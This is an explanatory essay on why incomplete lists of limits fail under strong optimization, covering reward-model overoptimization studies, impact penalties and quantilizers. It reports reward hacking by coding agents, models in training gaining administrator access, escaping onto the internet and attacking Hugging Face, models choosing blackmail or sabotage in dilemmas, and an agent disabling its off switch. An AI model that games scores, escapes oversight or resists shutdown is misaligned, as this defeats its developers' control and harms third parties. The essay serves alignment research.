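Written knowledge helps less when a new situation separates things that have always gone together, like the top and bottom digits in Armstrong's experiment. In a benchmark he described to Filan, a system that notices such a split should offer several possible meanings of its goal instead of silently choosing one. Sometimes nobody has worked out the answer yet. Armstrong's example is the statement that all men are created equal, which people eventually extended to votes for women, although the people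 who wrote it had not intended that.

### How much of human values safety requires

Even if a model can describe human values, designers still have to decide how much of that knowledge a safe system needs. Armstrong debated this online with fellow alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah (Shah co-wrote the paper about Alice's vase). Armstrong argued against first building a powerful AI that can do any task safely and adding human values afterwards. Yudkowsky had proposed testing such an AI by asking it to copy a strawberry without causing any large or dangerous side effects.

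Armstrong replied that "large" and "dangerous" have no meaning apart from human values. Suppose the AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. In terms of mass, killing everyone would be a trivial change, and it might help restore the balance. People would be mostly indifferent to the same weather arriving six days late, but they care intensely about who gets the AI's machines once the strawberry is finished. Every action involves tradeoffs of this kind. Armstrong concluded that an AI that can judge them all acceptably already has nearly all of human values.

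Byrnes thought this confused two very different requests. A woman might ask her assistant to help where possible, avoid anything she would find catastrophic, and do nothing when in doubt. Or she might ask the assistant to turn all her preferences into a formula and maximize it in every situation, however strange. The first request is manageable, but the second is extremely hard. In Byrnes's reconstruction, Armstrong assumes that each item on the list takes the designers one unit of effort, so a list long enough for the first request is nearly long enough for the second. But an AI that watched many videos of ordinary life could form a concept of behaviour that people widely regard as uncontroversial. More complicated norms would require more videos, but directing the AI at the finished concept would take no more effort.

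Armstrong then asked what such an AI should do if its actions would decide which of two new AI designs people deployed, and both would take the world into uncharted territory. Byrnes would have it treat "uncharted territory" as unacceptable and consult a person. To stop the AI from wording the question to get the answer it wants, he would have it send the person a record of its internal state that it couldn't edit. Shah said the AI should explain the options truthfully and ask, as a good personal assistant would. If the answer depended on the order of the questions, the AI could ask how the person would like to be consulted. Shah agreed that a safe AI needs some knowledge of human values but considered this a weak conclusion, since even GPT-3 had plenty.

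Another participant doubted that people's answers would be reliable if other AI systems were sending them arguments designed to persuade. Shah replied that this was a separate problem, because it didn't come from an AI's ignorance of what people want. It is separate, but it still matters for Shah's proposal, because a system that defers to people is only as safe as their answers.

Byrnes argues persuasively that designers who can point at a learned concept don't have to write down everything it contains, and Armstrong's argument doesn't show otherwise. But the concept also has to be accurate in unusual cases. Byrnes suggested accepting a plan only if it resembled "I'm causing destruction" by less than 1%, and similarly for other concepts, which is a range limit on learned variables. Someone in the discussion objected that a search for plans that meet written criteria will find bad ones, and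 the spike theorem suggests that learned criteria can fail in the same way. Byrnes's proposal is therefore much safer for an AI that mostly does what it has seen people do than for one that searches widely for plans with a low score.

### Knowing a value and being bound by it

How much an AI knows about human values doesn't determine how much they affect its choices. The AI that replaced heroin with cocaine could have predicted that its programmers would object, but its objective gave their objection no weight. Knowledge of human values can even help an AI do harm, as it did for the chatbot that singled out vulnerable users.

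Designers could ask a language model to write the list of limits and then give that list to a separate optimizer. The model's list would probably be much better than one they wrote themselves, and it would include passengers and oxygen. But the optimizer would still have no reason to protect anything the model left out, even something the model would have immediately identified as valuable if asked.

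A language model could instead judge every plan before the optimizer acts, which would cover many cases that no list mentions. Suppose the optimizer finds a million harmful plans that score higher than the best acceptable one, and the model wrongly approves one in 10,000 of them. A hundred harmful plans pass, and the optimizer carries out the highest-scoring one. Even if the model made only a hundredth as many mistakes, about one harmful plan would still pass, and the optimizer would choose it over every acceptable plan. A stronger optimizer finds more such plans, so it needs a more accurate judge. It may also find plans whose descriptions mislead the judge, which would make the error rate much higher than it was in testing.

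Developers could also try to build the values into the system that makes the plans, so that it would not choose a harmful plan even if no check would stop it. Teaching the system to describe the values more accurately would not be enough, because it can describe a value just as well whether or not that value guides its choices.

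## What trained AI systems do under limits and patches

Developers shape a language model's choices largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes something, a scoring rule rates it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements to predict which of two replies they would prefer. A reward model is a proxy for those preferences, so this training shows what happens when a real system optimizes strongly for a proxy. Experiments so far have tested only parts of the range-limit proposal, and many used models far weaker than today's.

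### Holding scores at the point where they stop helping

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, ran the experiment most like the proposal. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to supply the next line of an everyday conversation. One score measured how similar its wording was to the line in the original transcript, and another measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

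The researchers first trained the model to maximize each score alone, while tracking a separate evaluation that averaged several other measures of the quality and variety of its wording. Both times, the evaluation rose at first and then fell as the score kept rising. They call the turning point the proxy point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system showed the same rise and fall, apparently for a similar reason. Variety, for example, counts in the evaluation but in neither score, so it behaves like a variable missing from the list.

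The two scores influence each other, so the best pair of limits differs from the two separate turning points. Moskovitz and colleagues estimated the best pair from all their runs, then compared several ways of using it.

| Main objective | Rule for the two scores | Result on the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the original GPT-2 | Keep each score exactly at its limit | Best at the end of training |
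| Stay close to the original GPT-2 | Keep each score at or above its limit | Nearly as good |
| Maximize both scores | Keep each score at or below its limit | Less good, with unstable training |
| None | Penalize the squared distance from each limit | Worse than the first two |
| Maximize both scores, with a penalty for drifting from GPT-2 | None | Worse than the first two |

The first three methods keep adjusting the weight of each score during training. A score below its target gets more weight. Under the "exactly" rule, a score above its target can get a negative weight, which pushes it back down. The fourth method is essentially Pihlakas's squared formula with fixed weights, and its weaker result fits the argument that no fixed penalty reliably enforces a limit.

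The limits had to be set accurately. When the researchers set them 10% too low, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality. When they set them 10% too high, training pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. Moskovitz and colleagues found the right limits by repeatedly consulting the evaluation, which stood in for what they really wanted, and they list this need as a weakness of the method. A range copied from the past wouldn't have supplied those limits.

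In the two methods that did best, the model's only objective besides meeting the limits was to change as little as possible. The method closest to the range-limit proposal, which maximized both scores under upper limits, did less well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so it may be an engineering problem rather than a flaw in the idea. The study covers one dataset and two scores, and no people rated the conversations.

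Later researchers have used the method mainly as a point of comparison. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements it with one learned reward model instead of several scores, so it no longer resembles a list. Lists of hard limits do appear in current training. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a chatbot whose reply scores 1 if it passes checks on format, length and novelty, and 0 if it fails any of them. A good length can't make up for a bad format, but a dull reply that passes all three checks scores the same as a brilliant one.

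### Reward models that share their mistakes

Designers can use several reward models to guard against the mistakes of any one. Suppose each of five reward models wrongly approves one bad text in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five approve only one bad text in 100,000, but if they all make the same mistakes, they approve one in ten, the same as a single model.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such groups, called ensembles, in a simulation in which a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five base networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and its sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each network, for a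 total of 25 per task and network size.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary examples. But when two models built on different base networks each chose the best of 16 texts, they disagreed more than half the time. Their errors mattered most among the highest-scoring texts, which are the ones an optimizer selects.

Using an ensemble of reward models instead of one helped. When a single reward model chose the best of many candidate summaries of Reddit posts, its choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a base network and 90% for one with five different base networks. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also scored higher with a judge that lacked that training, but its ratings showed more cases where further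 training made the text worse.

Some of the remaining errors were large, because every member of the ensemble made them:

- Answers in the form of a list rose from about 8% of the human preference data to roughly half of a chatbot's replies.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and they copied much longer stretches of the original.
- Summaries that the researchers trained for factual accuracy became short and vague, with far fewer numbers.

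The vague summaries are a clear case of a missing variable. Any number in a summary could be wrong, so a model rewarded only for accuracy does better by leaving numbers out. Detail and accuracy compete here much as the forest and the factory's output did. The lists instead come from a false reading of a listed variable, quality. People in the preference data did not favour lists, so the reward models were wrong about quality, and training magnified the mistake.

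Eisenstein and colleagues also tried using the lowest of the five scores, which comes close to requiring a high score from every model. Overall this did worse than averaging them. Requiring high scores from more models can't remove an error that all the models share, and it can reject good text because one model scores it too low.

Researchers have since reduced the computing that ensembles need, for instance by averaging several reward models' parameters into one model (*UMM-RM*, 2025). But errors in reward models still affect widely used products. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to replies about mischievous creatures. OpenAI then trained new models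 on some of those replies, which strengthened the habit.

### Language models that overshoot a target

A developer could also instruct a trained model to keep certain variables near their targets. Pihlakas, who argues for giving AI systems homeostatic goals, worked with Kuriakose to test whether models can follow such an instruction (*BioBlue*, 2025). They gave several simple games to two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played every game ten times, for 100 steps at a time.

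In one game, the model decides how many potatoes to eat at each step while an internal level moves up or down at random. The model gains one point for every potato. If the level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points for each unit of distance. Both models mostly kept the level near its target.

When both models had two independent levels to manage, they often did well for a while and then drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to one level, then 20, then 25, and so on up to 325. The level finished 10,978 above its target of 100. When the model added 325 units, it gained 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 for overshooting.

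Both levels were on the list, the readings were accurate, and the model received the size of the loss after every step, so this failure involves neither a missing variable nor a close substitute. An optimizer maximizing those points would have stopped eating.

In another game, the model divides ten units between two stocks at each step, and each extra unit is worth less as a stock grows. Claude 3.5 Haiku tried several divisions, then gave all ten units to the same stock from step 11 onward. At the last step, it gained less than one point from the new units and lost 460 for the imbalance between the stocks. Adding a sentence about the benefits of balance to the instructions improved the results, but some runs still ended this way. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that once a model starts doing this, it usually doesn't recover.

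Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer two hypotheses about the cause. The models may be continuing the pattern of their own recent answers, which would explain the regular steps of five, or their training may have added rewards together in a way that favored concentrating on one. The two researchers publish selected runs instead of failure rates, and much stronger models have since replaced the two they tested. A better optimizer would probably not make this mistake, but it would then be more likely to fail in the ways the theorems describe.

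### What happens when developers block a shortcut

Current models provide more direct evidence about patches, because developers keep trying to stop them from cheating on tests. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking, which means scoring well by a method the designers didn't intend. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program so that it passes certain tests can instead write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers.

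How often this happens depends heavily on the task. According to Rogero, the evaluation organization METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark and judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful ones. The research group Transluce found severe misconduct in nearly 2% of records of ordinary coding sessions.

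These cases involve different kinds of failure. When an agent writes code that only recognizes the tests, a listed variable gives a false reading, because the program passes the tests but doesn't work. An agent that looks up a solution may deliver a program that works. The benchmark's designers wanted to measure skill, but their score doesn't record where the answer came from, so this failure is closer to a missing variable.

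A false reading can do damage even if no system is trying to exploit it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic process that kept rewriting an agent's instructions to improve its score. One of the agent's jobs was to flag missing tax clauses. Because of a mislabelled example, a correct warning counted as an error, so the process deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

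The simplest patch is to ask a model not to cheat, which barely worked in METR's 2025 tests. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to "reward hack", and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. A request doesn't make cheating impossible or less rewarding, so these results are more a sign of a weak patch than of a clever way around one.

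Technical blocks are a better test. When Alibaba's Qwen Team stopped its coding agents from using certain commands to fetch answers from the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands. These were close substitutes for the blocked ones, as in the heroin story.

A much more serious case occurred at OpenAI in 2026. According to Rogero, models in training exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to send messages through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their assigned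 tasks.

The first new route closely resembled the blocked one, as expected from Yudkowsky's account, but the attack on Hugging Face was quite different. Eurisko's second fleet also looked little like its first. Both cases suggest that a search for high scores often starts near the banned plan but can move away from it. OpenAI had also kept training the models while their exploits were succeeding, which gave them practice at finding ways around the repairs and may have strengthened the habit.

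*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) shows repeated patching under more controlled conditions. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict the scores of a stronger "expert" model, then trained a language model against the reward model. Whenever the language model began to exploit the reward model's errors, they corrected the reward model with new scores from the expert. The corrections worked each time, but the language model was exploiting the corrected version within 200 training steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments held up significantly better. This suggests that patches containing reasons block more exploits than patches containing only scores, although each new exploit may have had little in common with the last.

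Most of the sources Rogero reviews agree that developers can reduce reward hacking by making tests harder to exploit. Penalizing particular cheating patterns during training also reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Developers can reduce this effect with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that exploiting the score is allowed. The model still learns the exploit but doesn't also learn to disobey, though the method has known gaps.

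More capable models cheat more in some studies and less in others. Cursor found that they generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's models. ImpossibleBench found the same general trend, except among Anthropic's models, while SpecBench found less cheating in more capable models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, built to study how reward hacking develops. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry an exploit over from one problem to the next, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models do so much more readily.

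### Training on the test, and training on reasons

Armstrong hoped that a system could learn a general rule from a few patches, so that a ban on breaking white vases would also protect blue ones. Anthropic has since tried something similar with its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases.

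The obvious patch was to train the model on similar dilemmas. The researchers generated about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to do harm, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant discussing its values and why it was declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

Training on cases this close to the test did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which look for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. A developer who checked only the original test would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes a warning sign while leaving much of the problem in place.

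A less direct method generalized better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The assistant's answers followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This training text was about 1/28 the length of the larger set of test-like examples, but it lowered the rate on the original test just as much and gave better results on an audit.

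The difference came from the last step in preparing the conversations, not from their subject. In that step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without it, the rate on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no training at all. The model seems to have learned from the quality of the reasoning.

The narrow training failed in the way the clumsy robot's owners feared, because the model learned about the cases it saw but not about nearby ones. But the experiment doesn't show the model searching for a harmful act that its training had missed. This was a failure of generalization, and it would lead to a close substitute only if something then searched for the gaps. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found further evidence that examples alone don't settle which rule a model learns. They had two models study documents describing different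 values, then trained both on identical examples. The models learned different values from those examples.

The effect of teaching a model good reasons depends on what else its training rewards. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. Anthropic earlier found that training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour that came with reward hacking in casual chats but not in more complex tasks.

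### What much stronger optimizers might do

The systems in these experiments search far less thoroughly than the optimizers in the theorems. Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 candidate texts. If a reward model had a spike as rare as the one in the earlier example, one text in 100 trillion, then 64 random texts would have less than a one in a trillion chance of including it. Even a billion such sets would probably miss it. So the absence of disasters in these experiments is no evidence that the reward models lack such errors.

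Results from weak optimization can't easily be extended to stronger optimization. Developers usually limit optimization by penalizing a model for drifting from its original behaviour during training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the effect of errors in the reward grows exponentially as developers weaken this penalty. A reward model that works well under a strong penalty may fail badly under a weaker one, and developers can't tell from a test at one setting where it will start to fail.

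The experiments also can't show how much harm an omission would do in the real world, because that depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall. A summary can't contain fewer than zero numbers, and a summary without numbers harms hardly anyone. An optimizer with the same incentive that controlled farmland or a power grid could push an omitted attribute to a much more harmful level.

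## Alternatives that do not depend on a complete list

Designers who can't complete a list can try to protect what it leaves out in other ways. They can approve plans instead of banning them, penalize every kind of change, limit how hard the AI searches, or have it consult people as it goes. All of these can help with things the designers forgot, although some indirectly reintroduce a list.

### Approving plans instead of banning them

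Unlike a list of bans, a list of approved plans forbids everything it doesn't mention. If the AI in the heroin story had been allowed only to organize files, tell jokes and take out the garbage, it couldn't have switched to cocaine, even if its programmers had never thought of cocaine. Arbital warns that a list of dangerous variables becomes less reliable when an AI gains the ability to affect new things. Approved plans avoid this problem because the AI can't use a new ability until somebody approves a use for it.

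This protects unlisted variables as long as the approved plans are harmless. Suppose the factory's managers have only approved plans that take at most 2 units from each of the four attributes other than output. The AI can then raise output from 20 units to at most 28, and the forest keeps at least 18 units even though nobody listed it. The convex hull from the road junction tests works similarly, because it permits only mixtures of what safe drivers did.

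Restricting an AI to plans that people have approved makes it less useful. Suppose a task has a million acceptable plans whose scores follow a bell curve. The best will typically score about 4.9 standard deviations above average. If people have time to approve only 100, and choose them without regard to their scores, the best approved plan will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or roughly half the gain. The loss is greater when every good plan is of a kind nobody has tried, as might be true of a cure for cancer. The AI must also stop when no approved plan fits. Byrnes accepted that people shouldn't put such a cautious AI in charge of a car or a power grid, where stopping can be dangerous.

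People can recover some usefulness by approving kinds of plan instead of single plans, but then someone has to define each kind. "Paint the cars pink" covers ordinary paint and also Arbital's example of paint made of self-copying machines. An optimizer will choose whichever version scores highest, so a broad approval has gaps, like a ban. To close them, the designers would have to specify the approved kind's features, such as the paint's ingredients, and they could forget one. Approving exact actions avoids this problem, but an exact action can become harmful when circumstances change, as when a van route that was safe last year may now pass a new school.

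Developers might instead give an AI motives that keep it to acceptable behaviour. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that these motives needn't resemble human ones, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. The essay concedes that nearest unblocked strategies remain a worry, because an AI that also has long-term goals might find a way to go rogue that its other motives allow.

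### Penalizing change in general

Another approach is to have the AI change as little as possible. Arbital argues that this may be easier to teach than a list. Which variables matter is a complicated question of value, and missing one in training could be disastrous. "Have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training, though Arbital says nobody yet knows how to state this core precisely.

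One attempt is relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues define as

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the state that would have followed if it had done nothing at its last step. Comparing one step at a time removes the incentive for offsetting. |S| is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to state x and 0 if it can't, so the penalty is the share of all states that the agent has made itself unable to reach.

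Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side. An older penalty depended only on whether the agent could restore the baseline state exactly. The agent could not do so after either push, because pushing the box back would leave the agent on the wrong side of it. Both routes therefore got the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short one. Under relative reachability, if pushing the box into the corner cuts off 12 of 20 states and pushing it to the side cuts off 2, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.1. With this measure, the agent took the longer route.

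Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers can correct a mistaken objective only if the damage isn't already permanent. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place is easy to redirect, but one that breaks expensive equipment has spoiled many other goals, probably including the right one. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes any change in how well it could pursue them:

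R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the best total score the agent could still get on auxiliary goal i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent could score 10 and 6 on two auxiliary goals if it did nothing. If pushing the box into the corner lowers only the first score, to 4, the change is 6 out of a total of 16. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 6/16, or about 0.25 points.

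In one test, a switch turns the agent off unless the agent disables it within two steps. An agent with the full method left the switch alone, while one with relative reachability disabled it. Staying on increases what an agent can do, and relative reachability penalizes only losses. The full method also passed four other tests, including the one with the box. More surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, although none was defined in terms of boxes or people.

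These grids contain little besides the thing the agent shouldn't disturb, so a random goal has a good chance of involving it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that the method also works in much more complex simulated worlds but doesn't reliably prevent an AI from seeking power.

### Which changes count as large

Neither penalty requires a list of what people value, but neither is guaranteed to protect what they value. The simplest version of relative reachability ignores any change the agent could reverse. If the factory AI can move its 100 units back at any time, it can reduce health and clean air to 1 unit without penalty, and the workers will be ill in the meantime. The penalty gives the forest some protection only if the forest can't grow back.

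Armstrong's more fundamental objection is that "large" and "dangerous" have no meaning apart from human values. To illustrate this with a reachability penalty, a room's state might be described by whether a vase is intact and where each of ten specks of dust lies, with ten possible places for each speck. Breaking the vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, while gluing one speck to the floor puts nine-tenths out of reach, for a penalty of 0.9.

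Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about and learning those weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues expect a few goals related to the task, such as handling vases or keeping a room clean, to work well in more complicated settings. Either change would probably protect the vase, but the weights or goals amount to a new list of what matters.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the method to language models and openly uses such a list. It replaces the auxiliary goals with five overseers, which score each action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure under the supervision of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. An action's penalty was the difference between its scores and those of the safest available action, and the system strengthened the penalty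 after each avoidable violation. Without a penalty, the player's violation rate was 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the player earned about as many points as before. With a target of 5%, it fell to 6.2%, but points dropped by about a quarter. The benchmark's 13 categories of violation determined which action counted as safest and when the penalty rose. A harm outside these categories could have affected the penalty only if it changed one of the five scores.

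In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) accept that a measure of impact must depend on what people care about, but they expect it to be easier to learn than human values because people agree more about how big a change is than about whether it is good. Gandhi and Hitler, they suggest, would have agreed that invading Poland was a major event. Where people disagree, the AI can use the highest estimate, since overestimating an impact only makes the AI less useful. A rough measure could therefore be valuable, but leaving something out of it makes the AI underestimate its impact, which is dangerous.

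The strength of the penalty matters as well. Suppose the factory AI gains a point for each unit of output and loses μ points for each unit it takes from anything else. If μ is above 1, the AI does nothing, and if μ is below 1, it drains every attribute to the floor, so no setting is both safe and useful. Squaring the changes solves this problem. If the AI loses 0.1 times the square of each attribute's change, it takes exactly 5 units from each of the four, because taking more would add more to the penalty than it would gain in points. The forest stays at 15 units without its own limit, as long as the measure detects changes to it.

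A capable AI might also keep an impact penalty from counting its effects. Both formal penalties concern what the agent itself could do. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent could therefore build a second agent with no such restriction, or persuade a person to act for it. Arbital describes two AIs that back each other up. Each calculates that if it did nothing, the other would do the whole job, so each concludes that its own impact is almost zero.

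### Choosing at random from the best plans

One alternative is to use a weaker optimizer, such as a quantilizer. A quantilizer picks a plan at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution of plans, which might weight each plan by how likely a person would be to choose it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes.

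Let γ(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to q. It then picks plan a from this group with probability γ(a)/q. Its expected harm is

Σ (top plans) γ(a)c(a)/q ≤ (1/q) · Σ (all plans) γ(a)c(a)

The right-hand side is larger only because it also includes the plans outside the top group. A quantilizer therefore does at most 1/q times as much expected harm as the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100, so if one person in a million would choose some disastrous plan, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000 times. A maximizer chooses it every time if that plan has the highest score.

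This bound protects unlisted variables better than a general penalty does. The AI's calculations don't include the harm c, so the bound covers damage to the forest even if no one has thought of the forest. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score.

Suppose the output that the factory's managers would choose follows a bell curve with an average of 20 units and a standard deviation of 2, and that they take any extra output equally from the other attributes. The best 1% of these plans have an average output of about 25.3 units, which leaves about 18.7 units of forest. The AI gains about 5 units of output, compared with the 76 it could gain by draining everything.

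The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary plans already do some harm, such as polluting a river, a quantilizer may do up to 100 times as much. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions in a row. If an AI makes 20 decisions, each from the better half of ordinary choices, a particular sequence can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as it would be under ordinary choices. This matters if the harm comes from the whole sequence.

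*When to use quantilization* examines how to choose q. The guaranteed result is the average score of the top fraction q of plans minus k/q, where k is the average hidden harm of ordinary plans, meaning harm that the score doesn't count. If k is equivalent to 0.1 units of the factory's output, choosing from the top 1% guarantees only 15.3 units, while the top 10% guarantees 22.5 and imitating the managers guarantees 19.9. If k is 0.01, the top 1% is better than the top 10%. The designers therefore need to know k to choose q well, and they haven't measured it.

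The essay adds that ordinary plans may do hidden good as well as hidden harm. A quantilizer could keep the harm and lose the good that used to balance it, and in that case only imitation has a guarantee. According to the essay, this assumption fits fully autonomous AI, whose actions have complicated effects far into the future. Quantilizers therefore seem better suited to narrow tasks where people already perform fairly well.

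### Lists as a final check

The quantilizer bound also explains why handwritten criteria are safer for checking plans than for generating them. Suppose half of the plans people would ordinarily propose meet a list of range limits. If the AI draws from these ordinary plans at random until it gets one that meets the limits, no harmful plan becomes more than twice as likely as before. But if the AI searches all possible plans for the best one that meets the limits, it can be certain to choose a plan that people would propose only once in a million times.

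The reader who objected to Byrnes's 1% test made the same distinction, saying that such criteria can't be useful if the AI also uses them to generate its ideas. An incomplete list can still be useful alongside a quantilizer. If the AI chooses from the top 1% of the plans that pass the list, the factor in the bound rises from 100 to 200, but the list removes every harmful plan that fails it.

### Asking first and updating often

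An AI could also ask people before changing something whose importance it doesn't know. Krakovna and colleagues describe an earlier method by Shun Zhang and others in which designers mark some features as free to change, and the robot asks before changing any others. This protects a variable the designers forgot, since they never marked it. But the robot still has to represent that variable as a feature, or it won't know to ask about it.

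A plan may change thousands of features, and people can't answer a question about each. Arbital suggests showing them a plan's effects in order of size. An impact measure that can't tell good changes from bad could still rank the effects, because people would judge them themselves. It would only have to ensure that people didn't miss any large effects. This may be the most realistic use for such measures, although the dust example shows that a poor one would waste people's attention on trivial effects. Arbital also warns that the AI might try to influence what people approve.

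Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to keep an incomplete objective from doing damage. In one, the robot holds every attribute the objective omits at its present level. Its proxy is people's own utility function with those levels filled in, so the proxy score always equals their utility, and any increase in the score is a real gain. However, the robot must keep constant a large set of attributes that nobody has named, which they expect to remain difficult.

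The other way is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing without further assumptions, because between two updates the robot could raise output by a hundredth of a unit while destroying a hundred units of something else. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that everything it takes from omitted attributes goes into the ones the proxy counts. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of budget, small increases in the proxy score then make people better off. People have to update the proxy before the robot changes too much, so the robot's speed and the time between updates both need a limit.

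Suppose the factory starts with 5 units of output and 23.75 of everything else, and the AI raises output only by taking units from the forest. Utility starts at 14.28. If people check after every unit, they can stop the AI after nine units, when utility is 14.83 and another unit of forest is worth about as much as another unit of output. If they first check after 20 units, utility has fallen to 14.04. If they never check, the forest falls to 1 unit and utility to 12.83.

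Combining the two ideas leads to the best feasible state through the series of small exchanges between the most and least valuable attributes. But people can stop the AI after nine units only if they notice that the forest is shrinking and know how much it matters. Frequent updates give them more chances to notice, which helps most with slow, visible damage but doesn't help with something nobody is watching.

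### The four alternatives in the factory

In the table, every attribute starts at 20 units, and the forest is the one the designers forgot. The first row is for comparison and shows range limits that require at least 15 units of each of the other three attributes.

| Method | Output | Forest | Utility | What the forest's safety depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range limits without the forest | 54 | 1 | 12.11 | Somebody adding it to the list |
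| Approved plans | 28 | 18 | 14.89 | Past plans having spared it |
| Squared penalty on change | 40 | 15 | 14.52 | The measure registering it |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | about 25.3 | about 18.7 | about 14.94 | People rarely choosing to harm it |
| Asking first | 20 | 20 | 14.98 | The AI mentioning it and people refusing |

The exact figures depend on the example's settings, such as the strength of the penalty and the size of q. Doing nothing gives the highest utility only because this factory has no room for improvement.

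Approved plans and quantilizers can protect the forest even if nobody has thought about it, because they rely on what people have done or would ordinarily do. That protection weakens as the AI moves away from ordinary behaviour, which is also where a powerful optimizer would bring the largest benefits. The penalty and the questions allow the AI to go further, but they protect the forest only if something in the system represents it.
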